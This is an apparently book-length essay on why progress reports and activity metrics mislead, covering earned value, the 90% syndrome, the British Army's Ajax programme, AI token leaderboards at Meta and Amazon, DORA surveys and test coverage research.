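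Most misleading progress reports probably involve little deliberate deception. People underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they have little to gain by it. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Similarly, a developer who reports every week for two months that a feature needs one more week may believe it each time.

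Warnings can also weaken as they move up through a company. In a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Rosen and Tesser, participants took a telephone message asking a stranger to call home about either good or bad news. Participants passed on the good news more fully than the bad, and Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance to share bad news the "mum effect". In a company, a warning may have to pass through several such people. For example, a developer might tell her team leader that reminders fail for firms with several currencies and that she doesn't know why. The team leader writes "some open issues with reminders", the department head shortens this to "minor issues", and the board sees a green status. None of them has said anything plainly false. If each of four people passes on a warning 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time.

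The right remedy for a misleading report depends on its cause. Punishing false reports may deter liars, but it doesn't help with optimists, who believe what they report. It can also cause more warnings to be lost, because a manager who reported "minor issues" last month now has a reason to hide how serious they were. Comparing an estimate with similar past projects helps correct for optimism, and talking directly to developers helps a director hear warnings that managers have softened.

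In practice, the causes are hard to separate. A manager may avoid asking how the tests went because she suspects they went badly, and may not be sure whether she is being hopeful or dishonest.

### Earned value

Large engineering projects often use a more careful method than green lights. The US Department of Defense began requiring a form of it from major contractors in 1967. It is now called earned value, and it expresses progress as the budget for the work that is done:

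planned value = budget for the work that should be done by now

earned value = budget for the work that is done by now

schedule index = earned value / planned value

An index of 1 means the project is on schedule, and a lower index means it is behind. Managers also divide earned value by the money spent to see whether the work costs more than planned. This method is better than comparing spending with the budget, because a team can spend half its money and finish little of the work.

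Suppose the invoicing software consists of ten modules, each with a budget of 20,000 dollars, and the plan is to finish one every two weeks. After 16 weeks, eight modules should be done, so planned value is 160,000 dollars. The team has finished only two, but it has started six others and reports each as 90% done. Earned value is therefore 2 × 20,000 + 6 × 18,000 = 148,000 dollars, and the schedule index is 148,000 / 160,000 = 0.925. At that pace, the project will take 20 / 0.925 ≈ 21.6 weeks, so it looks less than two weeks late.

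But the six modules are only half done. The developers have written most of the code, but they have not yet integrated the modules, tested them or fixed the bugs that testing will find.

| Credit for each of the six unfinished modules | Earned value, in dollars | Schedule index | Forecast length, in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as reported | 148,000 | 0.93 | 22 |
| 50%, the true figure | 100,000 | 0.63 | 32 |
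| None until the module is finished | 40,000 | 0.25 | 80 |

Every row uses the same formula. The project is heading for a twelve-week delay, and it looks nearly on time only because someone typed 90 instead of 50.

The last row shows a common safeguard, giving no credit for unfinished work. Here it makes the forecast far too pessimistic, because it ignores the substantial work already done on six half-finished modules. The safeguard works better if the company divides each module into ten small pieces that someone can check, so that a half-finished module earns credit for about five. The team could still finish the easy pieces first, so even this index may look too good in the early weeks.

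The schedule index can mislead even when the reported figures are honest. Planned value stops growing after the planned end date, while earned value keeps rising until it equals the whole budget. In the example, with honest figures, the index is 0.63 in week 20 and 0.88 in week 28. It reaches 1 in week 32, when the team finishes twelve weeks late. A manager who reads only the index would think the project had caught up.

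Walt Lipke, who managed software work for the US Air Force, proposed a fix called earned schedule in 2003. It divides the time by which the plan called for the current earned value by the time that has passed. In week 28, the team has done the work planned by week 17.5, so the ratio is still 0.63 (17.5 / 28). The fix doesn't help if the percentages are wrong.

### The 90% syndrome

In *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (1988), Tarek Abdel-Hamid studied a pattern in which the reported share of finished work rises as planned until it reaches 80% or 90%, then hardly moves until the work is really complete. He simulated a NASA software project to look for the cause and concluded that the syndrome arises when people underestimate the work and also have no good way to see how much of it is done.

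Early in a software project, there is little to inspect, so people tend to judge progress by how much of the budget they have used. Suppose a team has a budget of 200,000 dollars and spends 10,000 a week on a job that will cost 400,000. In week 10, it has spent half the budget and reports that the job is 50% done, when it is 25% done. In week 18, it reports 90%, when the true figure is 45%. By then, the developers can see that a lot is still missing, so they stop relying on the budget, and the reported figure rises slowly through the nineties for another 22 weeks.

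Both conditions are necessary. If the job really cost 200,000 dollars, judging progress by spending would be roughly accurate. If the team could see its progress clearly, it would discover in the first few weeks that the estimate was too low, while it could still drop features or move the date.

Nobody in this example lied. The developers believed the plan, though a director who sees the project stuck at 90% may suspect them of having hidden the truth for months. The syndrome is therefore poor evidence of manipulation, although manipulation can make it worse.

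### Concealed rework

*The Liar's Club* (2003), by David Ford and John Sterman, examines deliberately misleading progress reports in projects where several teams work on connected parts at the same time. Such projects inevitably produce rework, which is work that someone has to redo because of an error or a change elsewhere. The title comes from managers' nickname for a weekly project meeting at which everyone hid that their own part was late.

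When several teams on a project are late, each has a reason to hide it. The first team to admit a delay takes the blame, while the whole schedule moves and the other late teams get extra time without asking for it. Each team therefore waits for another to go first, and a team that hides its problems well may never have to admit them. A manager who knows that other teams are hiding delays has even more reason to hide her own.

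Ford and Sterman simulated what happens when managers conceal rework they know about. At first the project looks healthier because nobody stops to repair anything. But other teams build on the faulty part and have to redo their own work when the fault comes out. Concealment makes the project take longer and cost more, and worsens the 90% syndrome. The companion paper, *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (2003), describes projects that stall near 90% complete and finish after about twice the planned time.

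Suppose an invoicing developer notices in March that the customer records have no field for the agreed payment date. Adding one would take two days. She says nothing, because the team is about to report its progress. By May, three other features use the records, and each would take three days to change. The repair would now take eleven days, and the team has less time to spare than it did in March.

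The simulation shows how concealment affects a project if it happens, but not how often it happens. Surveys can estimate that, though respondents may be reluctant to admit that they mislead their bosses.

### What project managers admit to

Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed 56 software project managers about their reports to senior management. They found that managers biased their reports 60% of the time, and that the bias was about twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. The bias did not differ significantly between high-risk and low-risk projects, which is worrying because senior managers depend on the reports most when a project is risky.

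Managers can benefit from pessimistic reports, because reporting trouble early lets them ask for more staff and later take credit for a recovery. Since some reports are biased this way, a director can't correct them all by assuming that every project is a little worse off than reported. Snow and colleagues estimated that only 10% to 15% of the biased reports were accurate, and those only because a pessimistic bias happened to cancel out the manager's own misjudgment of the project.

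The 60% figure is rough because it comes from 56 people. Managers who agree to answer questions about bias may also differ from those who don't, and some will have understated their own bias.

Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009), in *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, studied the relationship between project managers and the executives who receive their reports. Selective reporting means passing on some facts and leaving out others, so a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Their survey found that managers were more likely to slant a report when the executive reading it had more power over them. A company that puts a very senior person in charge of a troubled project to find out the truth may therefore get more selective reports.

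*The Linkage between Reporting Quality and Performance in IS Projects* (2007), an earlier survey by the same three researchers, found that projects with better reports also performed better. This could be because accurate reports let executives help in time. But we would see the same pattern even if reports had no effect, because honest reports are much easier to write when the news is good.

Keil and the three researchers drew on their years of studies to write *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an article for managers. They warned that executives often ignore the bad news they receive. Developers have little reason to risk another warning if their last one changed nothing.

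### The British Army's Ajax

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army. One of the programme's main milestones was initial operating capability, the point at which the Army can first use the vehicles on operations. In *Ajax vehicles on course for new delivery times*, the British government described this as a trained squadron that the Army could deploy and sustain for up to six months, and expected to reach this milestone between July and December 2025.

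By then, the Army badly needed the milestone. According to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), the Army had missed the original date of July 2020 and a revised date of June 2021, and government defence reviews in 2015 and 2021 had made it more dependent on Ajax.

Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the programme had met all the criteria on 23 July 2025 and that the Army had declared the milestone on 15 September (*General Dynamics*, 2026). He also said that the criteria predated the decision and covered safety as well as training, equipment and personnel (*Ajax Vehicles*, 2026).

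Pollard was uneasy, so on 4 November, the day before he was due to announce the milestone, he asked five senior people about the safety risk, including the head of the Army and the official in charge of the programme. They assured him that the problems were in the past, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*. The ministry then announced in a press release that Ajax could "deploy a squadron on operations", which Joint Forces News reprinted in *Initial Operating Capability for AJAX Finally Declared* (2025).

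A little over a week later, soldiers took the vehicles to Salisbury Plain for an exercise called Titan Storm. The Army stopped it after eight days, on 22 November, because about 30 soldiers (33 or 35 by later counts) had reported symptoms of noise and vibration injury. Pollard suspended the use of Ajax for training (Pollard, 2025). In January 2026, he withdrew the declaration, and the programme's senior official lost the post, as Markson (2026) reported in *‘Angry is an understatement’*.

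The ministry then asked Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority, to examine the events leading up to the declaration. In his review, published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that, with hindsight, the quality of the vehicle had been "well short of what would have been required for deployment on actual operations". Felstead quotes a long list of design and manufacturing faults that made the vehicles unreliable and hard to operate and maintain.

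Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers. He blamed optimism, poor communication, and failures to listen and to check, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). Pollard accepted the findings in a written statement to Parliament the same day.

This is milder than what ministers had said in January. The Defence Secretary, John Healey, told a parliamentary committee that "vital information was withheld", as UK Defence Journal reported in *Army withdraws Ajax IOC after ministers misled*. The two accounts can both be true. Ministers clearly lacked information that people below them had, but that can happen when each person leaves out a little and nobody sets out to deceive. Simcock's finding also concerns what leaders knew, so it doesn't rule out that someone lower down softened a report on purpose.

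The best evidence against blaming a few dishonest people is that the same thing had happened before. Clive Sheldon, a lawyer who reviewed the programme in 2023, had found that people were reluctant to raise problems and that their seniors did not always listen. By 2025, Ajax had entirely new leaders, yet Simcock found many of the same shortcomings and concluded that the causes were cultural and systemic. Lynch (2026) reported in *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* that soldiers had complained about the vehicle and the Army did not listen to them.

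Pollard's five assurances show why asking more people may add little. Five senior people who rely on largely the same reports from below will tend to make the same mistake, however honest they are, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent inspections of the vehicles would have been.

The Ajax failure also differs from the invoicing team's convenient definition of "released". By Pollard's account, the criteria predated the decision and the programme met them all, so the Army does not seem to have lowered its standard at the last moment. Either the list of criteria left out things that matter to a squadron on operations, such as whether crews can keep the vehicles running, or the people who checked it were too generous. A longer list would solve the first problem, but the second would need different checkers.

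The evidence that the target date was to blame is weak. The government had given itself until December, so the Army could have waited three more months without missing the target. Five years of delay may well have created a general wish to be finished, which would be harder to trace to any one date.

The soldiers' symptoms do not prove that Ajax is inherently dangerous. Army investigators found no single cause, and noise and vibration were below the legal limits. They pointed to a combination of factors, including wrongly tensioned tracks, loose or missing bolts, cold, poor air inside the vehicle and uneven training, as Pollard told Parliament in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026). Most of the symptoms were temporary, and by April 2026 all the soldiers had returned to normal duties. A panel of 51 experts later agreed that Ajax is safe when crews operate and maintain it correctly, according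 to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026). These findings support Simcock's criticism more than they weaken it, because the milestone was supposed to mean that a squadron could maintain its vehicles at war, in the cold and with crews of uneven experience.

On 30 November, Pollard announced another 2.2 billion pounds for Ajax, bringing the total to more than 8 billion for 589 vehicles. Some headlines presented the new money as the cost of repairing the vehicles. Pollard said most of it was for maintenance and support that the ministry had always planned, and the rest was for improvements such as automatic track tensioning. The 2.2 billion is therefore a poor estimate of what the early declaration cost.

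Some of the changes that followed directly address how the milestone failed. Under the new support contract, General Dynamics is to be paid for reliability and quality, not just for keeping spare parts in stock. The Army is putting separate named people in charge of operating and maintaining the vehicles, so that a commander who wants to use a vehicle cannot overrule the person who says it isn't fit. Pollard has also promised to use evidence, not "artificial timelines", to decide when to expand training. General Dynamics now sends his office a quality report every 30 days, which will help only if someone checks the reports against the vehicles.

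## Counting activity, from lines of code to AI tokens

A company that no longer trusts its progress reports can count activity instead. Software teams keep their code in systems that record every change, so a manager can see how much each engineer has done without asking anyone. An accurate count can still be a bad target because activity may correlate with value without causing it, a problem known as the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

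### Skill, activity and value

Suppose the invoicing company employs five engineers. The more skilled ones submit more changes to the code each month, and they also produce more value, in thousands of dollars a month:

changes = 5 × skill + habit + padding

value = 2 × skill + luck

Habit stands for harmless differences, such as whether an engineer submits work in large or small pieces. Padding is extra activity that engineers add because someone is counting, and it starts at zero. Changes have no effect on value in this model because the formula for value does not include them. The manager then orders everyone to double their changes.

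| Engineer | Skill | Changes before the order | Changes after it | Value before the order | Value after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 18 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 33 | 66 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 8 | 37 | 74 | 17 | 17 |
| E | 10 | 50 | 100 | 19 | 19 |

Before the order, the correlation between changes and value is 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. The best-fit line through the five points rises by about 357 dollars per change. If each change is worth that much, as the manager may assume, raising the average from 30 changes to 60 should raise the average value from 12,000 dollars to about 22,700. The engineers obey by submitting each piece of work in two halves, and the average value stays at 12,000. They may be acting in good faith, believing that the company prefers smaller pieces.

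The correlation between count and value is still 0.93 after the order, because everyone's count has doubled. A manager who checks only the correlation will find nothing wrong. The manager has to compare the totals to see that twice as many changes produced no more value.

The count is also useful for choosing people, both before and after the order to raise it. If the company wants its best engineer to lead a new project, it can pick the one with the most changes. This works because the count selects for skill, even though ordering engineers to raise it doesn't make them more skilled.

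Real activity does create some value, since an engineer who never changes the code produces very little. Suppose a third of the 357 dollars comes from the changes themselves. If the engineers doubled their real work, the average value would rise by a third of what the manager expected, to about 15,600 dollars. To measure the true share, the company would need to alter activity without altering skill. For example, it could give a faster coding tool to a random half of its teams and compare the value the two halves produce.

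### Lines of code and story points

Lines of code are among the oldest counts in software. A long program usually does more than a short one and takes longer to write, so the number of lines gives a rough idea of a project's size. It is a much weaker measure of one developer's work. Ralph, Baltes and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic Programming*, point out that the size of a change need not match its importance or difficulty, and that some developers write one dense line where others write several.

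In 1982, managers of Apple's Lisa computer project asked engineers to submit a weekly form stating how many lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it about six times as fast and 2,000 lines shorter, so he reported −2,000. His colleague Andy Hertzfeld recalled that the managers stopped asking Atkinson for the form a few weeks later.

An engineer who wants a higher line count can copy a block of code instead of reusing it. This can reduce the product's value, because whoever later finds a fault in the block has to fix every copy. Engineers can similarly pad test coverage, the share of the code that automatic tests run. AI has made padding almost effortless, since an agent can write thousands of lines in minutes. A high line count may therefore show only that someone asked an agent for the code.

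Story points avoid some of these problems because they describe tasks instead of code. A story point is a unit that a team makes up to compare the sizes of its own tasks. The invoicing team might give a new invoice layout 1 point and the payment reminders 8. If its remaining tasks add up to 120 points and it finishes 30 points every two weeks, it needs about eight more weeks. The forecast partly corrects itself, because a team that underestimates all its tasks also finishes fewer points every two weeks.

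Now suppose the company wants 60 points every two weeks. The team can meet that target immediately by doubling its estimates. The remaining tasks then total 240 points, so the forecast is still eight weeks, and the inflation does little harm unless the manager believes the team has become twice as productive. If the team inflates only the tasks it is about to finish, the forecast drops to four weeks and is badly wrong.

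Comparing story points between teams makes little sense, because one team may give 8 points to a task that another would give 3. Ron Jeffries, an early advocate of the methods that made story points popular, has written that he may have invented them and is sorry if he did.

### Deployment frequency

A deployment puts a new version of the software into live use. For many years, a team that deployed every day was probably a good one, because deploying that often required reliable automatic tests and a quick way to undo mistakes. Frequent deployments also help directly, because when each one contains a single small change, the team can easily tell which change caused a fault.

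A team can raise its deployment count by deploying trivial changes or splitting one change into five. The count can also rise because the software is getting worse. Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices* describes a company metric that divides the cost of developing software by the number of deployments. The researchers found that teams whose on-call engineers received more emergency alerts had a lower cost per deployment, because engineers often respond to an alert by deploying a repair. For example, a team that costs 50,000 dollars a month and deploys 20 times has a cost of 2,500 dollars per deployment. Five more deployments for emergency repairs would lower this to 2,000 dollars, a 20% improvement in the metric. The researchers acknowledged that such work may not be the most useful to customers in the long term.

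DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has probably done the most to popularise deployment frequency as a measure. It surveys people who work in software and now uses five measures. Three cover throughput: how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. The other two cover instability, which is the share of deployments that fail and the share that are unplanned repairs. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) defines high performance as high throughput with low instability.

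Measuring failure rate alongside deployment frequency makes careless speed less attractive, but it doesn't stop a team from splitting its work into more deployments. Suppose 2 of a team's 20 deployments fail, a failure rate of 10%. If the team splits its harmless changes until it has 100 deployments, the rate falls to 2%. Both measures improve, though users get the same software and the same two failures.

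### What the DORA surveys can show

DORA tells companies that the practices it studies improve organisational performance. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim that drew on earlier surveys, reported that companies with high delivery performance were about twice as likely to exceed their goals for profit, market share and productivity.

The model of the five engineers could also explain this result if we replace engineers with companies. A well-run company can hire good people and give them good tools, which may lead to both frequent deployments and high profits. A struggling company that ordered its teams to deploy more often would then gain much less than the survey suggests. Each respondent also rates both delivery and company performance, so people who are happy in their jobs may rate both highly. But nobody's pay depends on the answers, so respondents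 have less reason to inflate them than to inflate the numbers on their own company's dashboard.

In DORA's 2024 findings, people who used AI more reported lower throughput and more instability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) linked heavier AI use to higher throughput, but still to more instability. Google Cloud also reported a positive link between AI use and product performance, which is closer to value, though it too is self-reported.

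In a passage that RedMonk (2025) quotes, DORA compared two people with the same traits, environment and processes. It estimated that the one who used AI more would report being more effective, working for a better-performing organisation and having less stable software. This comparison can account only for differences that the survey measured, and skill is hard to measure with a questionnaire. Part of the gain in effectiveness may therefore come from better engineers adopting AI sooner. That would not explain the instability well, because better engineers would presumably cause fewer failures.

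The 2026 report is a guide to calculating the costs and benefits of AI that draws on the 2025 survey. In its sample calculation, DORA assumed that AI raised the failure rate from 5% to 6%, which cost the imaginary company $344,000 in downtime (InfoQ, 2026). The number of failures can rise proportionally more than the failure rate. If deployments double from 100 to 200 at the same time, failures go from 5 to 12. AI tools have improved a lot since the 2025 survey, so the gains and the instability may have changed.

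Companies that sell software-delivery tools have studied activity records rather than opinions. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more sets of changes into the shared code, while their organisations delivered no faster. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) covers more than 28 million automated runs for building, testing and deploying software. Average throughput rose by 59%, but almost all of the increase came from the top teams. In both datasets, managers could learn little from a large rise in activity about whether a typical team was delivering more to its customers.

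### AI use as a target

By early 2026, some large technology companies were also counting how many tokens their employees used. Tokens are the units of text, each about four characters long, by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. Ranking employees by token use therefore means ranking them by an expense.

Counting tokens was more useful when AI coding tools were new and few people used them heavily. Shopify created a ranking of token use in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the top users what they were doing, according to *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Shopify later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" so that people would not compete to top it.

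An employee at Meta built a ranking of coworkers by token use, called Claudeonomics after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Total use over 30 days exceeded 60 trillion tokens. Munis (2026) calculates in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the top user's tokens alone could have cost more than 1.4 million dollars. Gergely estimated that all the tokens would cost 900 million dollars at list prices, though Meta probably paid much less.

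The employee took the ranking down within two days of the first news report about it in April 2026. According to the closing notice, this was because data from the ranking had been shared outside the company. Meta said it had not asked for the removal. The ranking was unofficial, but employees had reason to care about it because Meta had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and had introduced larger bonuses for top performers.

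Meta engineers told Gergely that some colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages. One engineer suspected that Meta had wanted the extra token use all along, as training data for its own coding models. If so, token use was closer to Meta's goal than it seemed, but Gergely had no other evidence for this.

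Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended heavy token use by saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. This may well be true, but that engineer is like engineer E in the table, who has both the most changes and the most value. To know what the tokens contributed, we would need to know how productive Bosworth's engineer was without them and what an average engineer would do with the same budget.

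Fear of a low score seems to motivate people as strongly as the wish to win. A Microsoft engineer admitted to Gergely that, to avoid appearing to use AI too little, they asked it for answers that were already in the documentation and had it build prototypes only to throw them away. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend of $170 a month. According to an engineer there, many looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. These accounts come from a few anonymous people, so they are good evidence that padding occurred but not of how common it was.

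Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard scored employees by their use of AI tools, including the company's coding assistant, Kiro. A group of employees built it to make colleagues more aware of AI. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) describes an employee who was told in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. The employee then began automating pointless prompts and called this the most fun they had had at work.

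Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May 2026, saying the ranking had achieved its aim of spreading awareness. Several employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost (*Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*). Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell supported the suspicion about cost when he told staff that the ranking had driven up costs. He asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" (Human Resources Director, *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*; "tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible).

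Amazon said it did not require teams to use AI or treat individual use as a performance metric. But according to Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026), it also had a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and employees worried that managers were watching the numbers anyway.

Amazon turned to a measure called "normalised deployments" to judge AI use. *Human Resources Director* describes it as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, while the *Miami Herald* describes it as measuring AI-assisted code that ships. Either version is closer to value than a token count, because engineers no longer get credit for prototypes they throw away. Padding is also harder if someone has to review and deploy the code. However, padding a deployment count can do more harm than wasting tokens, which only costs money, because unnecessary code can break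 a live product.

### Amazon's memo of October 2026

Amazon returned to the subject on 27 October 2026, when it published a memo to its software engineers and their managers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Senior engineers had revised the company's description of the software engineer's role and debated how much it should mention AI. They expected any definition of good AI practice to look out of date within a year, so they based the description on an engineer's impact on customers, the business and the team. They still urged every engineer to learn to use AI as soon as possible.

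The engineers wrote that it was best to measure long-term outcomes and to judge engineers by them. But outcomes can arrive late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends. Amazon had therefore sometimes used input metrics, such as token use and the adoption of AI tools, or throughput metrics, such as the number of code changes and reviews. The engineers called all of these "deeply flawed", mainly because they are disconnected from what matters. They warned that using token counts as targets could raise costs, and that using line counts could make software more complicated. They trusted their colleagues' sense of responsibility to prevent this.

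They then defended the metrics, writing that input metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and should continue to do so for some time. Their reasons were that the teams that had embraced AI most, which Amazon calls frontier teams, were becoming more productive, and that people who were not adopting AI or raising their output metrics were falling behind.

The engineers concluded that these metrics were appropriate to use "with care and judgement" when thinking about one's career and an organisation's performance, and that Amazon would find better ones over time. They advised managers to look at the lowest tenth of AI users to learn why AI was not helping them, and at the highest tenth to check whether their delivery had risen to match. If AI did not help with an engineer's work, they called that "a finding, not a failing", and said the engineer should document it and discuss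 it with a manager. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) points out that the engineers did not say whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions.

A metric can be deeply flawed and still correlate well with results. In the model, changes correlate with value at 0.93 but have no effect on it, so the correlation alone does not justify asking anyone to raise the metric. The memo also gives no figure for the correlation and does not define the outputs that matter. If those outputs include code changes or deployments, the engineers have compared one kind of activity with another.

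Their two reasons fit more than one explanation. Frontier teams may be more productive because they use AI, or strong teams may have adopted AI first. Their second reason is also partly circular, because if the company judges progress by output metrics, a team that doesn't raise them falls behind by definition.

Amazon has better evidence that AI increases activity. In the talk *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, Liguori (2026) reported changes in deployment speed for 50 of the company's teams after most of a year. The better half achieved a median increase of 4.5 times, and some teams exceeded ten times. Fixed differences in skill can't explain this, because Liguori compared each team with its own past. Amazon Science had earlier compared teams as they adopted an AI coding assistant at different rates, and found that it sped up code reviews and deployments.

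But Liguori's results only weakly support counting tokens. She attributed the difference between the two halves to how they worked. The better teams wrote down what agents needed to know, improved their automatic tests and accepted a slow start, while the others added AI assistants to their old routines. If she is right, a company that rewards AI use alone could get many more teams of the second kind. Her comparison could not isolate the effect of these habits, and faster deployment does not prove that customers benefited.

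The memo's prediction that the correlation will last is also doubtful, because following the memo's advice may weaken the correlation. If engineers A and B, worried about being among the lowest users, pad their counts to 50 while the other three change nothing, the correlation in the model falls from 0.93 to −0.16. The two least skilled engineers then have the same count as the best one, and an honest engineer with 33 changes has the lowest count. Some engineers will always be in the lowest tenth, however much everyone uses AI, so the pressure to pad continues even when adoption is high.

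This depends as much on what engineers believe about the metrics as on Amazon's formal rules. In June, the company told Fortune (2026) that it discouraged using tokens to measure developer productivity. But an engineer who reads in October that token use is reasonable to consider for their career may well treat it as a target. The advice on the highest tenth is better, because a manager who compares heavy use with actual delivery is checking whether the two are linked instead of assuming it. Amazon could go further by randomly choosing which teams get extra help with AI first, then comparing what their customers gain.

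### Far more code per engineer

AI can also raise output without any padding. Anthropic has said that Claude writes most of the company's code, but that alone doesn't show how much more value its engineers produce.

Suppose AI agents let each engineer at the invoicing company contribute 25 times as much code as two years ago, and the company doesn't reward anyone for contributing more code. Normal differences in skill or working hours could not explain an increase that large, so the company can be confident that AI has changed how it produces code.

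A company whose engineers each produce 25 times as much code can't conclude that each produces 25 times as much value. When code becomes easier to produce, people use it for jobs that weren't previously worth the effort, such as building a tool that someone needs for one afternoon. These jobs may be worthwhile, but on average they are worth less than the jobs engineers chose when code was harder to produce. If value grew with the square root of the amount of code, for example, 25 times the code would produce five times the value. The actual increase could be larger or smaller, and the company can't work it out from line counts. Sales would be a closer measure of value, but they also depend on prices, marketing and what rivals offer.

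Higher output can be very valuable when a company has a good way to reject what doesn't work. If Spotify tested twice as many ideas and about 12% still succeeded, it would find twice as many improvements. AI has helped to more than double the number of code changes Spotify merges each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Many of those changes are probably maintenance that no customer would notice. The increase also led the company to review its testing and its ability to undo faulty releases.

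## Passing tests as a stand-in for working software

AI agents can write code faster than people can read it, so companies rely heavily on automated tests to decide which code to keep. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. For example, the invoicing team might check that a $100 invoice with 20% tax comes to $120. A program's tests form its test suite, and the share it passes is a much better proxy for working software than a count of lines or AI tokens, because a program that fails a sound test has a fault.

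A test suite checks only a sample of what a program has to do. Suppose an invoicing program will meet 10,000 combinations of currency, tax rate and discount, and the suite checks a random 50 of them. If the developers try to handle every invoice and get 9,000 combinations right, the program will pass about 45 of the 50 tests, and usually between 41 and 49. The pass rate is then a fair estimate of how much works. Passing all 50 would be strong evidence of good software, since a program that got 6% of the combinations wrong would do so only about 5% of the time.

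Suppose the developers have to pass all 50 tests by Friday, so they write a special rule for each of the five failures. The pass rate rises from 90% to 100%, but the number of combinations the software handles rises only from 9,000 to 9,005. If they had looked for a shared cause of the five failures, they might have fixed hundreds of combinations. A program containing only the 50 expected answers would pass every test and fail on 99.5% of the combinations.

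This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The pass rate tracks quality over the range that developers reach by solving the problem, but stops tracking it when they push the rate higher by other means. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a proxy can fail like this. First, people may have fitted too simple a rule to the usual range. A company that saw faults halve when it doubled its tests, for example, might expect the same from every later doubling. Second, the process behind the score may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The special rules fit the second description, because the last five passes come from a different kind of work than the first 45.

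Developers who write the special rules knowing that they are useless to customers are also gaming the tests. Other developers may write them in good faith because they believe each failure is an isolated fault.

### Test coverage

Companies also need to judge the tests themselves, and they usually do so by measuring test coverage. Its simplest form, statement coverage, is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run. Stricter forms count the branches a program can take, such as "overdue" and "not overdue", or the combinations of conditions that lead to each branch.

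A test can run a faulty line of code and still pass. Suppose a program should send a reminder a set number of days after a payment is due, but it counts from the invoice date instead. A test with an invoice due on the day of issue runs the faulty line and passes, because the two dates are the same. A test can also run the whole program without checking any result.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites by drawing tests at random from those of five large Java programs. They measured each suite's effectiveness with mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with a small deliberate error, and counts how many errors the suite detects.

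Suites with higher coverage detected many more errors. The rank correlation, which is 1 if ordering suites by coverage also orders them by errors detected, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But suites with more tests tend to have higher coverage and detect more errors, so the researchers also compared suites with equal numbers of tests. The correlation then fell to low or moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time, which handles dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

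Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding code that nobody has tested, but that companies should not use it as a quality target. Stricter forms of coverage were no more informative than statement coverage, so they doubted the value of an American aviation standard that requires a strict form for the most critical aircraft software. Their evidence here is weak, because their random test suites rarely reached very high coverage.

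Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), a team that included Holmes, qualified this result in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, arguing that researchers should not hold the number of tests constant. Developers normally raise coverage by writing more tests, and small suites with high coverage hardly exist in practice. Comparing suites of equal size may therefore leave out much of the benefit that a company would get from higher coverage. The team also reviewed a study of 250 Java projects in which coverage strongly predicted the share of errors detected, and the number of tests added nothing to the prediction. Both results can be right, because that study compared projects with one another, while Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites for the same program.

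*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises two more studies. Kochhar and colleagues studied the history of two large systems and found a moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in one and a strong one in the other. Chekam and colleagues found that tests detect significantly more failures only once coverage is high, a range that the random suites of 2014 mostly did not reach.

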